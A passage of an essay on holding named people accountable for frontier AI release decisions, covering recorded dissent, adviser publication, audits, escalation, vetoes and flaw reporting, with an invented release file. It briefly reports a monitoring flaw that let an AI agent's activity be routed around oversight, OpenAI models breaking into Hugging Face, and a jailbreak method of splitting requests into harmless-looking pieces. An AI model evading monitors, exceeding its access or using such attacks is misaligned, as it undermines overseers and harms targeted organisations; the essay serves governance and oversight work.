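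Personal liability can also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend. The British evaluation found unintended consequences such as a lack of diversity in recruitment, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A lab executive might likewise keep a strong model from hospital security teams that need it, because nobody sues over an attack the model would have prevented.

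They propose reviewing the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the person who signed off on the release disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, responded to warnings and refrained from retaliating against critics. This fits laboratory evidence that people think more carefully when they are held accountable for how they decide. Decision-makers would still be somewhat defensive, because reviewers who know that a hospital lost its computers will struggle to ignore that when judging the decision.

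### Written answers and recorded dissent

A lab could require the signer to answer every adverse recommendation in writing before the launch, because a signature alone doesn't show how the signer judged the advice. US agencies must similarly answer significant comments on a proposed rule. The adviser would number the recommendations, and the signer would accept or reject each one and give the evidence for that decision. Of the possible requirements, this one most directly serves the test about reasons.

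The easiest way for a lab to fake a response to an adviser's concern is to reply that it takes the concern seriously. It might also persuade advisers to soften a draft until nothing adverse remains, or write its answers after the launch. Dated drafts would let an auditor detect the softening and the late answers. Letting the adviser add a line on whether the answer addresses the concern would also help, because a non-expert reader may not notice an evasion.

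Staff and advisers often disagree with each other, so the lab should record dissent as well as the majority view. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record that states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An overseer would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that names the decision-maker but not the critics, so that a junior employee could object safely.

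Before a rocket launch, the flight director asks each station in turn for a "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the launch. A lab could ask its teams and outside advisers the same question without giving them all a veto. Nobody could then treat silence as agreement, and the named decision-maker would have to explain any decision to go ahead over a "no-go".

Recorded dissent helps meet the test about reasons and gives investigators evidence if they later consider consequences. But managers can settle disagreements by phone and then hold a unanimous poll, which keeps the dissent off the record. One way to check for this is to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. If a lab's records show two years of releases without any objections or changes, its staff are probably raising their objections off the record.

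### Should advisers be free to publish?

In Sweden, a council of senior judges examines important bills before parliament votes. It can't block a bill, but the government publishes the council's opinion with it, so everyone can see when the government goes against the judges' advice. A lab could give its testers and advisory boards the same right to have their opinions published. Publication helps meet the test about reasons, because an unanswered objection looks bad. If the lab has named the person who signs the decision, any bad publicity is also more likely to reach that person.

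*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators embedded in a lab publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control. The lab could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. The lab would then publish which recommendations it would adopt, when it would adopt them, and why it had declined the others.

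How much an evaluator with a right to publish can disclose depends on how narrowly "sensitive" is defined. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Under those terms, an evaluator might be able to publish little more than that description.

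Openness carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and that a court may be able to demand documents once a lab has shared them. Attackers can also learn from a tester's report how to repeat an attack. A lab can reduce many of these risks by publishing the recommendation and its answer while an overseer keeps the technical evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a lab keep a record's content secret, but never its existence. The lab should state a reason and an end date for whatever it withholds, since it could otherwise cite "security" indefinitely to hide something embarrassing.

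Candour is harder to protect, because some advisers will speak more bluntly in private. A lab can let them do so during drafting, but it should publish their final recommendation. If a warning stays private and doesn't change the decision, outsiders can't ask why.

### Time, access and who pays the testers

A minimum testing period makes it more likely that the decision-maker will have serious advice to answer, which indirectly helps meet the criterion about giving reasons. It also removes the excuse that the testers ran out of time. It does not name a responsible person or penalize anyone.

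Any fixed number of days will be wrong for some models. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. Even then, they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on the questions an assessment must answer and its maximum length. For a release, a lab could allow at least 20 working days with the final version, and longer if the agreed tests aren't finished. Without these requirements, it could count the days from when testers get an early snapshot, or hand over the final version with a usage limit that they reach within hours.

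Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that labs publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. The comparison doesn't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't show how good it was. But the public should know if labs are building models faster every year and reviewers aren't checking them any faster.

Somebody other than the lab should choose the testers and pay them, preferably from a fund that all labs contribute to. This makes the advice more credible, and a tester who criticises a release doesn't risk losing the next contract. The lab could still get its way by influencing who runs the fund or making access unpleasant for testers it dislikes. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask who can dismiss the testers as well as who pays them.

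Brundage and colleagues go further and propose audits of whole companies. They define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors see | What they could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an outside connection, and some internal documents | They found no glaring problem in the system they tested | $300,000–$600,000 |
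| 2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, decision records, interviews across the company | The lab followed its own release procedure for this model | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, as it happens | No major training run or release escaped them | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The lab isn't deceiving them, even if it is trying hard to | Several million dollars a year |

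In January 2026 they thought the first level was already feasible and the second would be by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that could sell such audits, but they warn that auditors at the first level take the company's statements largely at face value.

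For release decisions, the second level matters most. These auditors read release checklists and ask staff how decisions are made in practice, so they could discover that the person who signed hadn't really decided. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. Nobody outside Anthropic could check this for Apollo's results on Claude Opus 4. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when the company made an important change. One lead auditor would answer for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work, so that the audit doesn't create its own problem of many hands.

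### Who could stop the release?

Consultation needs a procedure for handling advice that a lab rejects. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its own AI agents. Changing one setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another flaw less than 24 hours after METR identified it, but METR's public report describes no procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

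Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation path. Findings go first to a designated senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must formally account for the company's response. If a concern is serious or remains unresolved, it goes to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. As the practice matures, the worst cases would go to a government agency if the company's own bodies failed to act. They don't define how serious a concern must be, so a lab could avoid escalation by classifying everything as minor. Their proposal mainly concerns AI that labs use internally. For a release, each step would need a deadline so that the board met before the model became public.

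Escalation partly meets all three tests, since it identifies who must respond and brings that person's answer to people who can discipline them, but it doesn't let an outsider stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that power through a contract listing a short, published set of actions that an independent supervisor could halt, including the release of a model above a stated capability level. The power would take effect only once enough labs had signed, to avoid penalising the first lab to agree.

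A veto gives the decision-maker an immediate reason to answer well, because a poor answer can stop the launch. But a lab could accept a veto that applies only above a threshold no model ever reaches. The body that holds the veto may also hesitate to use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

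Critics can fairly object that a veto moves responsibility to whoever holds it. Sweden's 1809 constitution did this on purpose. It made a decision by the king void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister answered for it. A chief executive in the king's position would make release decisions with a co-signer's consent, and the co-signer would answer for them.

The two sides can avoid this by signing different statements. The chief executive states that releasing the model is right, and a named official of the outside body states that the body found no grounds to stop the release, and gives reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, though their concern is that it might never use its power. Some responsibility still moves to the outside body, which is acceptable if the body is competent but not if it depends on the lab's employees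 to do its checking, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### Flaws that outsiders find after the launch

People who find a flaw after launch often don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and a researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to their competitors.

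A free system for reporting flaws, built after consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations, has six required fields. Reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and the system adjusts the remaining questions to their answers. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

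When a report reaches both the lab and a security agency, it is harder for the lab to deny later that it was told. But FLARE-AI can't require anyone at the lab to reply, and it isn't intended for legally required reports. Its creators haven't yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes. The system doesn't store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract criminals. To meet the test about reasons, a lab would have to add each serious report to the release file and have the person who signed the release answer it.

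### A worked release file

The file below is invented. Anna Reyes, chief executive of a lab called Larkfield, is deciding whether to release Lark 3, a model that writes and runs code. An independent fund has chosen and paid the outside testers.

| Date | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Access | The testers receive the final version, with and without safeguards, for at least 20 working days. |
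| March 19 | Adverse advice | The testers obtain working attack code in 14 of 50 attempts by splitting requests into harmless-looking pieces. They recommend withholding the code-running feature until Larkfield fixes this. |
| March 23 | Government test | A government institute reports no new findings on cyberattacks. It states that it did not test for biological risks and that its report is not an approval. |
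| March 26 | Fix and retest | Larkfield adds a filter that reads whole conversations. The same testers now succeed in 3 of 50 attempts and still advise against a general release of the feature. |
| March 29 | Dissent | Five team leaders say "go". The head of misuse monitoring says "no-go", because an attacker could spread the pieces over several accounts. |
| March 30 | Answers | Reyes accepts the testers' advice for the general public and limits the feature to verified organisations, because hospitals and software companies need it to find their own flaws. She accepts that the monitoring chief is right about multiple accounts, but rejects a delay because verification makes such accounts harder to open. She will suspend the feature if more than five attacks get past the filter in any week. |
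| April 2 | Outside body | A named official records why the body will not stop the release, and notes that the multiple-account attack remains untested. |
| April 3 | Signature | Reyes signs for this exact version, lists the warnings she has read and accepts the remaining risk. |
| April 4 | Publication | Larkfield releases the model with a public version of the file, which leaves out the attack prompts and the dissenter's name. |
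| May 4 | Review | Reyes reports to the board on attacks, new flaw reports and whether her reasons still hold. |

Suppose that in June a criminal uses several accounts at a verified company to attack a hospital. The outside body had warned Reyes about this gap, so she can't claim ignorance and its official can't say the body overlooked the problem. But the attack alone doesn't show that she decided badly. The board would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on verification, and whether anyone had tested the multiple-account attack after the warning. It would also look at the weekly counts. If they show seven successful attacks in the second week of May and the feature was still running in June, Reyes has to explain why she didn't suspend it.
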